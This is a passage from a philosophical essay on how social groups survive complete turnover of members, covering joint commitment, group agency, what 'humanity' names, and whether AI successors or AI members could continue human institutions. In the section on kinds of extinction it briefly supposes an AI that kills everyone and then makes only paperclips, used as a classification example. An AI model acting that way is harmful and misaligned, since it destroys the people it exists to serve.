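AI systems could do the recognising as well as fill the posts. Software might manage the landlord's accounts and the tenants' payments, and decide whose signature to accept. If AI runs the institutions while humans live outside them, humans may still pay the committee and obey the courts. On Hindriks's approach, their acceptance could help maintain an institution's status even though none of them belonged to it. With full replacement, no humans would be left in the group to do this, and the norms would need other support.

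Passinsky's remark that a border would not outlast humankind suggests that norms need someone to hold them. But in her example nobody is left on the island once the humans are gone, so it doesn't show that the holders must be human. If norms need only expectations and penalties, AI systems could presumably keep them in force, because software can predict what other systems will do and refuse to deal with those that break the rules. It is much less certain that AI systems could do this if norms also need holders who can feel offence or guilt.

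The definitions also differ on whether a group's members must be human. Epstein defines a social group as made up of people and only people, and leaves non-human groups aside, so three AI systems could not be a social group in his sense, however many others recognised them. Passinsky's theory is more open. She holds that a kind's function determines which components are suitable, and she counts software among the possible components of immaterial social objects such as online stores.

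Even if AI systems can hold norms, they still have to get them from somewhere. Systems that humans elect, instruct and correct would receive the committee's rules much as Dee received them from Bo and Cy. Systems that humans appoint in advance to take over when the last human leaves might too. But if the humans vanished, and AI systems later found the rule book and began to follow it, those systems would be in the same position as the settlers.

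## Groups as joint commitments and as agents

When Dee joined the committee in March, Bo and Cy could expect her to come to meetings and complain if she didn't. The settlers who found the old rule book, by contrast, could follow every rule in it without owing anything to the people who wrote it. Margaret Gilbert thinks that obligations like Dee's make several people into a group. Christian List and Philip Pettit are more interested in how some groups form views and stick to them, and conclude that those groups are agents. A committee can have beliefs and aims on either account, but the accounts differ about what has to last when its members leave.

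### Committing together

Gilbert, who has written about joint commitment since *On Social Facts* (1989), starts from a personal decision in *Joint Commitment* (2015). Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Even if she chose the cafe on a whim, she has made a mistake, because she hasn't changed her mind. Her decision constrains her, though she can cancel it whenever she likes. A joint commitment also constrains people, but two or more of them make it together and it applies to them as one.

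Making one is easy. If Bob asks Lily whether they shall dance and she agrees, they are jointly committed to dancing together. In the basic case, the condition is roughly this:

People are jointly committed to doing something as a body if and only if each has openly expressed readiness to be so committed with the others and it is common knowledge among them that all have done so.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. "Doing" something includes believing it or aiming at it, and people do it "as a body" when their actions together resemble those of a single agent. If Ann, Bo and Cy are jointly committed to believing as a body that the shed roof is sound, Bo shouldn't announce at a meeting that it leaks, but he may speak for himself and say that he *personally* thinks it leaks. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in any way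 a plural subject.

A joint commitment gives its parties rights. Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops, Marta can demand that he go on, but a bystander can't. If he wants to go home, he needs her agreement, because no party can normally cancel a joint commitment alone. But the parties can set different terms from the start. Patty and Fred walk up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both, so either may stop at any time. A rule that committee members may resign works in much the same way. If Ann leaves a committee with this rule, Bo and Cy have in effect agreed to her departure in advance.

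A group's aims can also differ from those of its members. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) describes Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway. When a passer-by asks how far they intend to go, Olive says "to the top", and Gilbert thinks this is true. One might object that by then they have only an agreement, with no intention behind it. Gilbert can reply that they would still have to consult each other before changing the plan. This shows that something still binds them, but it is less clear that it is an intention.

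### Joining a commitment that others made

In Gilbert's basic case, a joint commitment applies to exactly the people who make it, which seems to leave out a newcomer such as Fay.

A plural subject may be nothing more than its members, so appealing to it doesn't explain how a group could outlast them. Gilbert denies that a new centre of consciousness arises when people commit themselves together. In Preyer and Peter's collection *The Joint Commitment Account* (2018), Donald Baxter argues that a plural subject is several people insofar as a joint commitment unites them. This distinguishes the quiz team from the committee, because a different commitment unites Ann, Bo and Cy in each. But Ann, Bo and Cy can't become Dee, Eli and Fay, however united they are. If the committee survives their replacement on Gilbert's account, the commitment itself must be able to pass to new people.

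Her treatment of large populations suggests how it could. Most citizens of a country will never meet, and they don't know of each other as individuals. Lefkowitz, in a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, sets out the conditions under which she thinks they can still be jointly committed:

- they share a conception of the population, such as "people living on the island";
- each is ready to enter the commitment with all the others;
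- each has expressed that readiness under this description;
- the readiness is common knowledge in the population.

People can form a joint commitment without knowing each other's names, and they can express their readiness for it through a series of ordinary actions if the background makes the meaning of those actions clear. Gilbert treats it as an empirical question whether a particular population meets the conditions. Common knowledge is hard to achieve across a whole country, so the populations of some states may well not meet them.

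"Members of the allotment committee" is a description of the same kind. Perhaps Ann, Bo and Cy committed themselves in January as members of the committee, along with anyone else who might become one. When Fay takes her seat in September, she expresses her readiness under that description and becomes a party to the commitment they made. Alternatively, every newcomer makes a new commitment with the members who remain. The committee would then have had four joint commitments by October, and we would need something else to explain why all four belonged to one committee.

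Who can release the members from a commitment is also evidence of whose commitment it is. Suppose the January committee committed itself to keeping one plot free for the village school, and in October the members want to rent it out. Hardly anyone would accept that Dee, Eli and Fay need permission from Ann, Bo and Cy, as they would if the commitment still belonged only to its makers. If it belongs to whoever is on the committee, Dee, Eli and Fay can cancel it together, although Dee can't do so alone. This is a good reason to think that the parties to a committee's commitments are its current members.

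A group would then last as long as the joint commitment that constitutes it, provided that new members become parties to that commitment. Some commitments are more durable than others. Lefkowitz reports that Gilbert distinguishes a commitment to obey a particular person from a commitment to obey anyone who meets certain conditions. If the members had committed themselves to obeying Ann, they would have had nobody to obey after she left. A commitment to obey the chair requires them to obey Dee as soon as she takes over.

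Lefkowitz doubts that joint commitments always give people a reason to act. Gilbert thinks they do, even when someone enters one under threat. In her example, Jack surprises Carol as she robs his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert accepts that Jack has no moral duty to keep quiet, but holds that he still has an obligation to Carol. Lefkowitz replies that the promise makes it intelligible for Carol to complain if Jack calls the police, but that he wouldn't be irrational to ignore her. This seems right about Jack, and it may apply to many people who had little choice about which state they live in. But the objection is stronger against Gilbert's theory of political duty than against her theory of groups. A group could persist because its members still make demands of each other in its name, whether or not those demands give anyone a good reason to comply.

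### Three judges and an inconsistent court

List and Pettit's account begins with a problem about voting. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes an example from work on courts by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person and caused the injury through negligence.

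| | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities contradict each other. If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable, but if they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, they find the defendant liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can guarantee that it follows its members' majorities on every question or that its views are consistent, but not both.

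A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Pettit imagines three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise has a majority of two to one. If they decide by voting on each premise, the group will give up the pay rise although all three workers are against it.

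List and Pettit proved that this is more than a quirk of majority voting. Tuomela's review of their book *Group Agency* reports four conditions that one might want a method of combining judgments to meet. They amount to the following:

- Universal domain: the method works whatever consistent and complete judgments the members have.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete.
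- Anonymity: every member's judgments count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgments is complete if, for each proposition under discussion, it includes either the proposition or its denial. List and Pettit proved that no method meets all four conditions. The example of the three judges shows why. Let *p* be that negligence caused the injury and *q* that there was a duty of care. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court can consider only how many judges accept a proposition, and the same numbers must be enough for it to accept any proposition.

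1. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both *p* and *q*".
2. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three propositions, which contradict each other.
3. If two votes are not enough, the court accepts neither *p* nor "not both *p* and *q*". To be complete, it must then accept "not *p*" and "both *p* and *q*", which also contradict each other.

A group must give up at least one of these conditions. If a court required unanimity, it would leave many questions undecided, and if it always adopted judge C's opinions, it would have no views except C's. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity by letting some propositions, such as the premises, take priority over others. They conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition generally can't be a function of its members' judgments on that same proposition. So if a group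 must decide every question, give its members equal weight and stay consistent whatever they think, it will sometimes hold a view that most of them reject.

### A committee that keeps its own views

A group can also face the dilemma over time. Pettit's example is a political party that in March promises not to raise taxes, in June promises more defence spending, and in September has to decide on other spending. Even if every member has consistent views, the majority views on the three issues may be inconsistent, and the party will be ridiculed if it announces them all. Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will run into this problem, because its past decisions limit what it can now decide. The group can sometimes resolve the conflict by revising an earlier decision, but nobody could rely on it if it always did so.

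Pettit thinks that groups that manage this are agents. According to *Group Agency*, an agent represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act to bring the two closer together. Pettit adds that an agent must keep its attitudes over time and revise them in a broadly rational way. A court or company can do this without a brain, since what counts is how the attitudes work. Such groups also make promises and answer for breaking them, so Pettit is willing to call them persons, though "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They need members to exist, but the criteria don't require any particular member to stay.

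This suggests a persistence condition:

An earlier and a later group agent are the same agent if and only if the later one's attitudes developed from the earlier one's through the group's own decision procedure, and any changes to that procedure were made using the procedure in force at the time.

The allotment committee meets it. Suppose it takes decisions by majority vote and keeps to them until it repeals them.

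| Month | Members | What the committee has decided |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ann, Bo, Cy | keep rents at £30; pay for the shed |
| July | Cy, Dee, Eli | keep rents at £30; pay for the shed; build a fence |
| October | Dee, Eli, Fay | raise rents to £35; pay for the shed; build a fence; buy a mower |

By October the committee can't afford a mower unless it raises the rents or gives up the fence. All three members want the mower. Dee would give up the fence, while Eli and Fay would raise the rents. If they voted for the mower and changed nothing else, the committee would have plans it couldn't carry out. Instead they repeal the decision on rents by two votes to one. None of them made that decision, but they have to deal with it because it is still the committee's. The decision to pay for the shed still stands, so they pay the landlord's bill.

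The condition also explains why the settlers were wrong to claim to be the old committee. They adopted its procedure but none of its decisions, and they didn't think they had to either keep or repeal the lease. If they had found the minutes too and copied out every decision, their views would have matched the committee's, but only because the settlers had chosen to adopt them.

The case is harder to judge if a fire destroys the committee's minutes and Dee, Eli and Fay can't recall a single decision. They still hold their seats under the old procedure, so most people would say that the committee has survived and still owes the rent. The condition should probably allow a committee to lose many of its attitudes by accident as long as its procedure continues. But the more the condition relies on procedure, the less it differs from the view that norms hold the committee together.

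We also can't identify "the group's own decision procedure" without already knowing which group we mean. Norm theorists had the same difficulty with amendments to a rule book. We can reduce it by tracing the procedure through the people who used it and passed it on, without mentioning the group. This is reasonable, but the committee's survival then depends on relations between past and present members as well as on its state of mind.

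Another problem is that a group may still exist after it stops being an agent. Many courts let each judge vote on the outcome, so they can issue inconsistent rulings. If a court became too inconsistent to count as an agent, lawyers would still think the court existed. The condition is therefore a better test of whether the same *agent* still exists than of whether the same *group* does.

### Bratman's less demanding institutions

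Michael Bratman's theory, which starts from the plans of individuals, fits these inconsistent courts better. On his early account, which Gilbert summarises, you and I intend to paint a house together if each of us intends that we paint it, and that we do so because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between us. This account requires no joint commitment. Gilbert objects that Ned and Olive share an intention to reach the top of the hill although neither personally intends it.

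A university or a city council seems even further from this model. Its intentions can survive changes of staff, and a clerk may help carry them out without sharing or even knowing them. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman therefore adds what he calls social procedural rules. According to the review *Bratman on Institutional Agency*, he bases them on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of social rules. Hart thought that people have a social rule when they generally behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard for criticising each other. The allotment committee's rule might be to do whatever two of its three members vote for at a proper meeting. The committee intends to build the fence because a vote under this rule approved it.

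Bratman agrees with List and Pettit that institutions can have intentions, but he sets weaker conditions for having them. Roth (2023), in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains that Bratman describes a form of intention that is decoupled from reasons. If Cy voted for the fence to keep out deer and Eli voted for it to please a neighbour, the committee may intend to build it without having a reason of its own. *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* draws a related contrast from Bratman's work between a person's intentions, which belong to a web of attitudes that marks the boundaries of that person's mind, and shared intentions, which generally don't belong to such a web.

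On Bratman's approach, the committee could plausibly survive complete turnover as long as people kept following its procedure, even if its decisions were incoherent. This brings Bratman close to those who think norms hold groups together. His approach fits real committees well, but it gives up much of what made group agents interesting, because a committee that merely produces decisions has less of a mind that could survive turnover.

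### Whether group attitudes are only shorthand

Some philosophers think that groups have no minds. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s, in a passage that Pettit quotes, that when we talk about a group's beliefs we are indirectly talking about its members' beliefs. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. If he is right, a group has no attitudes of its own that could outlast its members.

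The company that gives up its pay rise is a strong counterexample to the view that "the company has decided to give up the pay rise" is short for "all or most of its workers have decided to", since the workers all oppose the decision. But an individualist can offer a longer translation that is true and mentions only individuals. Perhaps the sentence means that a majority accepted each premise and that the workers go along with a procedure for drawing the conclusion.

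List and Pettit accept most of this. They hold that a group's attitudes *supervene* on those of its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless its members' attitudes, or the way these fit together, also differ. They deny only that each group attitude matches the members' attitudes on the same question. They think a company's own views often explain its actions more simply, since many combinations of individual opinions could have produced those views. Tuomela replies that the members, or at least some individuals, still choose the procedure that gives the group this independence.

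Turnover weakens that reply, since Dee, Eli and Fay didn't choose the committee's procedure. It also shows that a group's attitudes can't depend only on what its present members think. Imagine two committees whose current members have the same opinions and accept that old decisions stand until someone repeals them. None of them has read the minutes. In one committee, former members decided to keep a plot for the school, and in the other they didn't, so the committees have different standing decisions. An individualist can include the former members in the translation without appealing to a mysterious group spirit. But "the committee intends to keep the plot" would then be shorthand for a long account of people who have left, and no longer a report of what its members have in mind.

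Individualists have a better argument from tactical voting. Judge A thinks the defendant isn't liable, but knows that the court will decide by voting on the premises. If A votes insincerely that negligence did not cause the injury, the majority on that premise changes and the court finds the defendant not liable. We can't understand this result if we look only at what the court believes. Tuomela notes that List and Pettit devote a chapter to designing groups that can resist such behaviour. They can also point out that the court's ruling stands whatever A privately thought. So although we need the judges' motives to explain how the court reached its view, we still need that view to explain what happens to the defendant.

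### Groups that neither account covers

Some groups fit one account better than the other. José and Marta are a plural subject on their way to the bank, but they don't have much of a group mind. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) holds that acting together isn't enough to make people a group agent. They must also be able to pursue their goals flexibly in varied circumstances, and to make and honour commitments through a spokesperson or some agreed way of speaking for the group. A large company can do this even if most of its staff never vote on anything. Pettit thinks that members can endorse a procedure simply by not using their power to leave or object. Gilbert would ask whether they had openly expressed their readiness to be committed with the others, which staff who only wanted the wages may not have done.

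Many other groups don't fit either account. Pettit sets aside the pedestrians on a street, people with even telephone numbers, and people who share an accent that affects how others treat them. He also sets aside linguistic groups, whose members don't act for a common purpose even though what they share affects how they behave towards each other. An electorate may favour both lower taxes and higher spending in an opinion poll, but nobody can accuse it of breaking its word, because it has no way of making its views consistent. Left-handed people haven't made a joint commitment or adopted a decision procedure, so neither account gives them a persistence condition.

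It matters little if these accounts don't count left-handed people as a group, but it matters more if they leave out the racial groups that Thomasson traces to outsiders' norms. Gilbert, List and Pettit would have to say that these are groups only in a looser sense, or leave them to another theory. Families and nations are mixed cases, since some members make plans together and others, such as babies, can't. Humanity may be a harder case still, because it has no common procedure for deciding most things.

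## What kind of group humanity is

More than one and a half billion people were alive in 1900. All of them have died, but humanity has survived this complete turnover without elections, seats or a rule book. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. The key difference seems to be whether others will outlive them.

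Whether those others could be AI systems depends on what "humanity" means. The word might refer to a biological species, everyone who is human, a civilisation or a single agent, and each of these persists under different conditions.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts from a dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. About four people are born every second, so if humanity were just the people now alive, there would be a different humanity several times a second. Finneron-Burns doubts that most people hold this view when pressed. She thinks they talk about humanity more like a corporation, which stays the same while people come and go.

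### A species united by descent

Philosophers traditionally thought of a species as a class, which includes anything with the right features, wherever and whenever it lives. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is instead an individual, a single concrete thing with a place and a history, like an organism. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), Hull argued that species could not have the role they do in evolution unless they were individuals. On this view Ann is part of *Homo sapiens*, much as a cell is part of Ann. She is part of it because of her ancestry, whatever her traits.

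One of Hull's arguments, which *The individuality thesis (3 ways)* (2016) summarises, is short:

1. Species evolve.
2. Classes do not evolve.
3. So species are not classes.

A population of pale moths illustrates step 2. The population can become darker over many generations, but the class of pale moths can't, because it excludes anything dark. Hull also argued that no list of essential features could define a species, because a species can keep changing without any fixed limit.

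Someone who likes Effingham's sets of dated memberships could resist step 2, because on that approach a moth species evolves if its set pairs later dates with darker moths, and the species doesn't have to be an individual. *The individuality of species* (Quarfood 1999) concludes that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to, and that philosophers have somewhat exaggerated the importance of the issue. It adds that evidence of natural selection between whole species would strengthen Hull's case.

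If Hull is right, the persistence condition is roughly this:

Two populations living at different times belong to the same species if and only if reproduction links them within one lineage and neither has branched off as a new species.

*Homo sapiens* meets the condition that members be related by descent, since generations of parents and children link the people of 1900 to the people of today. AI systems don't meet it, because humans build them, as beavers build dams, but do not give birth to them.

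Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but this doesn't make them part of the human lineage. The lineages that matter in Hull's theory consist of organisms that reproduce, and a parrot that learns to talk from its owner doesn't become the owner's relative. *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella, 2026) suggests that an AI left behind after our deaths could be a "spiritual heir" for those who see it that way, but such an heir wouldn't be a descendant in Hull's sense. If AI systems began to copy themselves with small variations, they would start a lineage of their own.

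The rival view, that species are kinds, also implies that an AI system is not human, but for different reasons. In *Historical Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2018) argues that history is part of what makes an organism belong to its species, but that this historical part requires an intrinsic one, which concerns the organism itself. An AI system has neither human parents nor human biology, so it lacks both parts. On the older view that only features matter, it is still not human because it lacks the biology.

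The views disagree about stranger cases. Suppose a laboratory assembles a baby from simple chemicals, exactly like any other baby but with no parents. She is human if only features matter, but not if ancestry is necessary, even though she could grow up and have children with someone who is human. Most people would probably call her human, which is some evidence that the everyday meaning of "human" depends more on features than Hull's theory does.

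A defender of AI membership might therefore propose that humanity is a kind defined by other features, such as reason and language. Some AI systems may have these features. But a kind that requires them can't be *Homo sapiens*, because newborn babies belong to the species and don't have them yet.

So an AI system can't join the species, however many posts it holds. The species survives if humanity's membership becomes a mix of humans and AI systems, though only the humans belong to the species. It also survives if AI runs the institutions while humans live on outside them. Replacing every human with an AI system would end the species, whether it happened gradually or suddenly. Descendants with heavily edited genes are harder to classify, because they might still be born of human parents, and the species might change so slowly that no generation clearly belonged to a new one.

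### Everyone who is human

People also use "humanity" to mean a feature group, everyone who is human. Its members need no common ancestor or organisation. Only humans can belong to it, so an AI system can't be a member, just as a right-handed person can't belong to the group of left-handed people.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that AI systems are excluded by definition from the group of all humans. Similarly, a married man is excluded by definition from the group of all bachelors, but a bachelors' club can change its rules and admit him. The argument leaves open whether the group of all humans is what people care about when they ask whether humanity will survive.

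Several philosophers have proposed wider definitions. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes two. Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "existential risk", defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Moral status is what makes a being matter for its own sake. Finneron-Burns reports that Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about threats to humanity's future, would also include new kinds of moral agents if we gave rise to them.

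All three definitions combine a feature with an origin. Aliens who were our moral equals would not be human on any of them, because they didn't come from Earth or from us. The definitions are therefore more like accounts of a lineage than they first appear, but the lineage can be very loose. If humans died out next year and octopuses evolved into brilliant engineers ten million years later, the octopuses would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so humanity would exist again on Bostrom's definition. But it is hard to believe that we would have survived as octopuses. Bostrom's definition works better as a statement of what he wants to protect than as an account of what humanity is.

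Greaves and MacAskill exclude the octopuses by requiring descent from us, presumably counting anything we manufacture as a descendant. Their definition still relies on moral status to make something human, and moral status might do this in two ways.

Dee is a committee member because the village grants that status, but people seem to be human whether or not others recognise them as human. Slave owners often refused to treat enslaved people as fully human. Those people were surely human all along, even where nobody recognised it, and this is a large part of why their treatment was so wrong.

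Alternatively, the status could depend on something about the individual, such as being conscious or able to act for moral reasons. Then no one could take it away by refusing to recognize it. But we already call a being with that kind of standing a "person". If we met intelligent aliens, we might owe them everything we owe each other without thinking they were human. An AI system could be in the same position.

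People might one day extend the word "humanity" to AI systems, much as they count an adopted child as a full member of a family, although families usually grow by birth. But a family can adopt because it is also a household, with meals, names and obligations that a newcomer can come to share. A group defined only by its members being human has nothing comparable to join, so humanity can adopt newcomers only if it is more than a feature group.

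### A civilisation of linked institutions

Finneron-Burns uses three imaginary cases to argue that humans could continue without humanity. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so people can no longer produce science, art or complex language. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a brutal world government. She concludes that humanity would have ended in all three cases, and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

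The wretched world doesn't support this conclusion. If a government made everyone miserable, we would naturally complain about what it was doing to humanity, and humanity must exist for anything to be done to it. Misery can make humanity less worth having without ending it. Finneron-Burns sees that flourishing could instead be what gives humanity its value, but her definition makes it part of what humanity is.

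The virus case is more persuasive because everyone is still alive and biologically human, yet the courts, laboratories and orchestras have all stopped for good. Mantella cites the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but something people would call humanity is lost.

The philosopher Johann Frick imagines people continuing as separate generations, each of which starts from nothing and doesn't know that the previous one existed. The species survives in this case, which Finneron-Burns also discusses, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by humanity does not. These people have lost culture rather than intelligence, since they can all reason as well as anyone now alive but nothing has been passed down to them. The settlers who arrived in the empty village were not taught by its earlier inhabitants either, but they at least found a rule book.

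"Humanity" sometimes seems to name an organised group, a civilisation of linked institutions, languages and practices. This civilisation may not be organised enough to be one group.

Humanity certainly has some organization. A person in Lima can telephone a person in Lagos because governments and companies have agreed on a system of numbers. Banks settle each other's payments, scientists check results from other continents, and courts sometimes enforce foreign judgments. These links form a network, but most of the positions in it belong to its parts. A judge has a position in a court and a cashier has one in a bank, but humanity as a whole has no treasurer. If the network is a group at all, its direct members may be states, companies and other institutions rather than individual people, just as the members of a county federation are village committees.

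Ritchie's idea of a structure can cover this, since institutions can occupy positions as individuals do. Epstein's conditions for faculty committees don't fit well, because civilisation had no founding act and no outside body can disband it. That leaves handover and practice as the criteria for survival, as with a sovereign state. By that standard, a later civilisation is the same as an earlier one if its institutions and practices came from the earlier one's through people who learned them, used them and passed them on. This is enough to show that our civilisation survived the twentieth century, but not to settle whether it would survive a collapse that left a few languages, some farms and no cities.

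A more serious difficulty is that not everyone has always been part of the network. After the sea cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people lived for thousands of years without contact with anyone else. They shared no institutions with Rome or China, but they were as much a part of humanity as the Romans were. If humanity were a worldwide civilisation, it would be only a few centuries old, and earlier there would have been several humanities or none. Finneron-Burns notes that if humanity is just human beings collectively, people on different planets would form one humanity even if they lived independently. That seems right as a claim about the ordinary word.

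The civilisation is therefore real enough, but "humanity" isn't a very good name for it. It still matters here because it is the only candidate so far that newcomers could join by taking up a post. An AI system might take over the work of a court clerk, then of a judge, and the links between institutions don't obviously require a human at each end. If AI systems can be members, the civilisation could survive even if they gradually took every place. But a civilisation also includes marriages, prayers, lullabies and jokes. If AI systems ran all the institutions while humans lived on outside them, the humans would have lost their offices but not entirely left the civilisation.

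### Humanity as an agent

Ord goes further and treats humanity as if it were one agent. In *The Precipice* he compares it to an adolescent, strong enough to do serious damage but lacking patience and prudence. He asks what plan it would follow if it were wise and could act as one. He presents this as an idealisation, since real people are divided and often can't coordinate.

Ord also writes of "our future" and "our potential". Finneron-Burns points out that she is forty, can expect about forty-three more years, and is unlikely to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House. The potential Ord describes can't be hers, so it seems to belong to humanity. That may be so, but something can have a long future and great potential without having a mind or making decisions. A forest can, and Finneron-Burns herself compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace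 the old ones.

The main objection is that humanity has no procedure for settling conflicts between its views. Nearly every government has joined the Paris climate agreement, yet some of those governments plan to produce more oil and gas. If humanity were an agent, this would be a conflict in its plans, like the allotment committee's fence and mower. Dee, Eli and Fay could resolve their conflict by meeting and repealing a decision, but no one can call a meeting at which humanity chooses between the climate agreement and more oil and gas.

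The best evidence on the other side is the end of smallpox. The World Health Organization led a campaign in which Cold War rivals cooperated, and in 1980 it declared the disease eradicated. We can explain the campaign by what the organisation's governing assembly, staff and member states did, even though people naturally say that humanity eradicated smallpox. Most people had no vote on the campaign, and many never heard of it. The United Nations General Assembly comes closer to a general procedure, but its members are states, and most of its resolutions don't bind them.

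It may be better to treat agency as a matter of degree, and say that humanity has a little of it on a few subjects. If so, the attitudes that humanity would have to keep as its members are replaced are few and scattered, and AI systems would have very little to continue or end.

This could change if, in fifty years, a worldwide council of humans and AI systems made binding decisions and kept them consistent. AI systems might make this possible by handling billions of people's opinions at once. There would then be an agent, but it would have begun with its decision procedure, so it would be much younger than the species. It could later survive the loss of all its human members if the procedure continued. Its survival would not show that the humanity of 1900 had survived, because no such agent existed in 1900.

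Ord's idealised agent also raises the question of membership, because one must decide who belongs to humanity before asking what it would do if it were wise. His definition of humanity includes any new moral agents we give rise to, so AI systems could become members as humanity matures. His comparison of humanity to an adolescent adds no support for including them, since one could equally imagine an agent made up only of human beings.

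### When humans give way to successors

"Human extinction" is ambiguous in much the same way as "humanity". The philosopher Émile Torres has done more than anyone to separate its meanings, and counts at least six. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines the three that bear most on AI:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors to take its place.
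- Normative extinction: humans have successors, but these lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

The notes to FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023) also list premature extinction, which, judging by its name, seems to concern when humanity ends more than what humanity is.

The three kinds of extinction don't always occur together. If intelligent machines take over as the last humans die peacefully, there is terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same is true if an AI kills everyone, since the AI remains. If it then does nothing but make paperclips, there is also normative extinction. Mantella uses "normative extinction" more broadly, for the loss of whatever properties we think matter, so it can occur even while *Homo sapiens* survives. Finneron-Burns's virus could cause normative extinction in this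 broader sense.

Torres defines a successor as anything that comes after us. Taken literally, this would include rats, and final extinction would require the death of nearly all life. Torres's examples are all things that people make or become, so the definition presumably should require some such link to us.

A successor is also usually distinct from what it succeeds. When a new committee takes over the old one's lease, the old committee has ended. Calling AI systems humanity's successors therefore suggests that humanity has ended. But on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, AI systems with the right status and descent are human, so their taking over is turnover within humanity, like the deaths and births since 1900. The two sides can therefore agree about every event and still disagree about whether humanity was replaced.

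Torres offers a minimal definition of extinction that works with any account of humanity, on which humans have gone extinct if there were once instances of humanity and later there are none. This definition fits a feature group well, but a group that is one historical thing needs a fuller one. If exact duplicates of human beings evolved on another planet a million years after the last human died, they would be instances of the same type, but on Hull's view they would be a different species, just as the next village's committee is not Ann's.

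The table compares three possible futures. In the first, the AI systems are conscious and have moral status comparable to ours.

| What "humanity" names | Humans die out and AI systems run the institutions | Humans die out and an AI makes only paperclips | Humans live on but civilisation collapses for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| a species | ends | ends | survives |
| everyone biologically human | has no members left | has no members left | survives |
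| humans and their moral equals descended from them | survives | ends, if the AI lacks moral status | survives |
| a civilisation | may survive | ends | ends |
| a group agent | hardly exists yet | hardly exists yet | hardly exists yet |

The first future is only terminal extinction, the second is both terminal and normative extinction, and the third is none of Torres's three types. Terminal extinction therefore matches the end of the species almost exactly. None of the three matches the end of a civilisation, which can collapse while billions of people are alive and might continue after they have gone. Oddly, humanity would survive in the paperclip case under Bostrom's definition, because an AI that makes paperclips is intelligent and comes from Earth, so he could call the outcome a catastrophe but not extinction.

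In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that the wide definitions of humanity mislead the public. Most people equate humanity with *Homo sapiens*, so when they hear that we must avoid human extinction, they think the speaker wants to save our species, but some speakers would be content for AI to replace it. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres describes two groups who favour the end of the species: those who want no successors, and those who want to hand the world over to digital ones. The second group can sincerely say they oppose human extinction, because they mean final extinction, in which our species leaves no successors.

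Torres calls the wide definition a linguistic trick. That is unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state their definition openly, but Torres's worry about public debate is reasonable, because few people who hear a slogan will have read the paper that defines its terms. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, makes the more useful point that we learn little from "I oppose human extinction" until the speaker explains what would count as extinction.

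When a *New York Times* interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, said that many other questions were implicit in that one, and then said yes. Torres uses the exchange to introduce a criticism of people who want to transform or replace the species. But Thiel was right that there was more than one question. Someone could consistently want *Homo sapiens* to last while expecting other beings to take over its civilisation.

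That combination is possible if AI runs the institutions while humans live on outside them. Torres considers the possibility that "legacy humans" might live alongside their successors, perhaps in pens like sheep or in homes like dogs. They might also live comfortably in their own towns. None of Torres's three kinds of extinction has happened in these cases, because the species and its members are still there. Meanwhile, the courts, banks and laboratories may have an unbroken history going back to the ones that humans founded. A historian asked what had become of humanity could reasonably point either to the people in the towns or to the institutions that no longer had any people in them.

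## Whether AI systems can be members of a group

AI systems could hear a court's cases, write its judgments and schedule its hearings, and the court might still have no members. The systems might only be equipment that its former members left running. To tell whether a group has survived with AI members, we need to know what makes an AI system a member rather than equipment.

### Tools, occupants and members

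Suppose Fay leaves the allotment committee in November and an AI system takes over her work as secretary. Its relation to the committee could be any of these:

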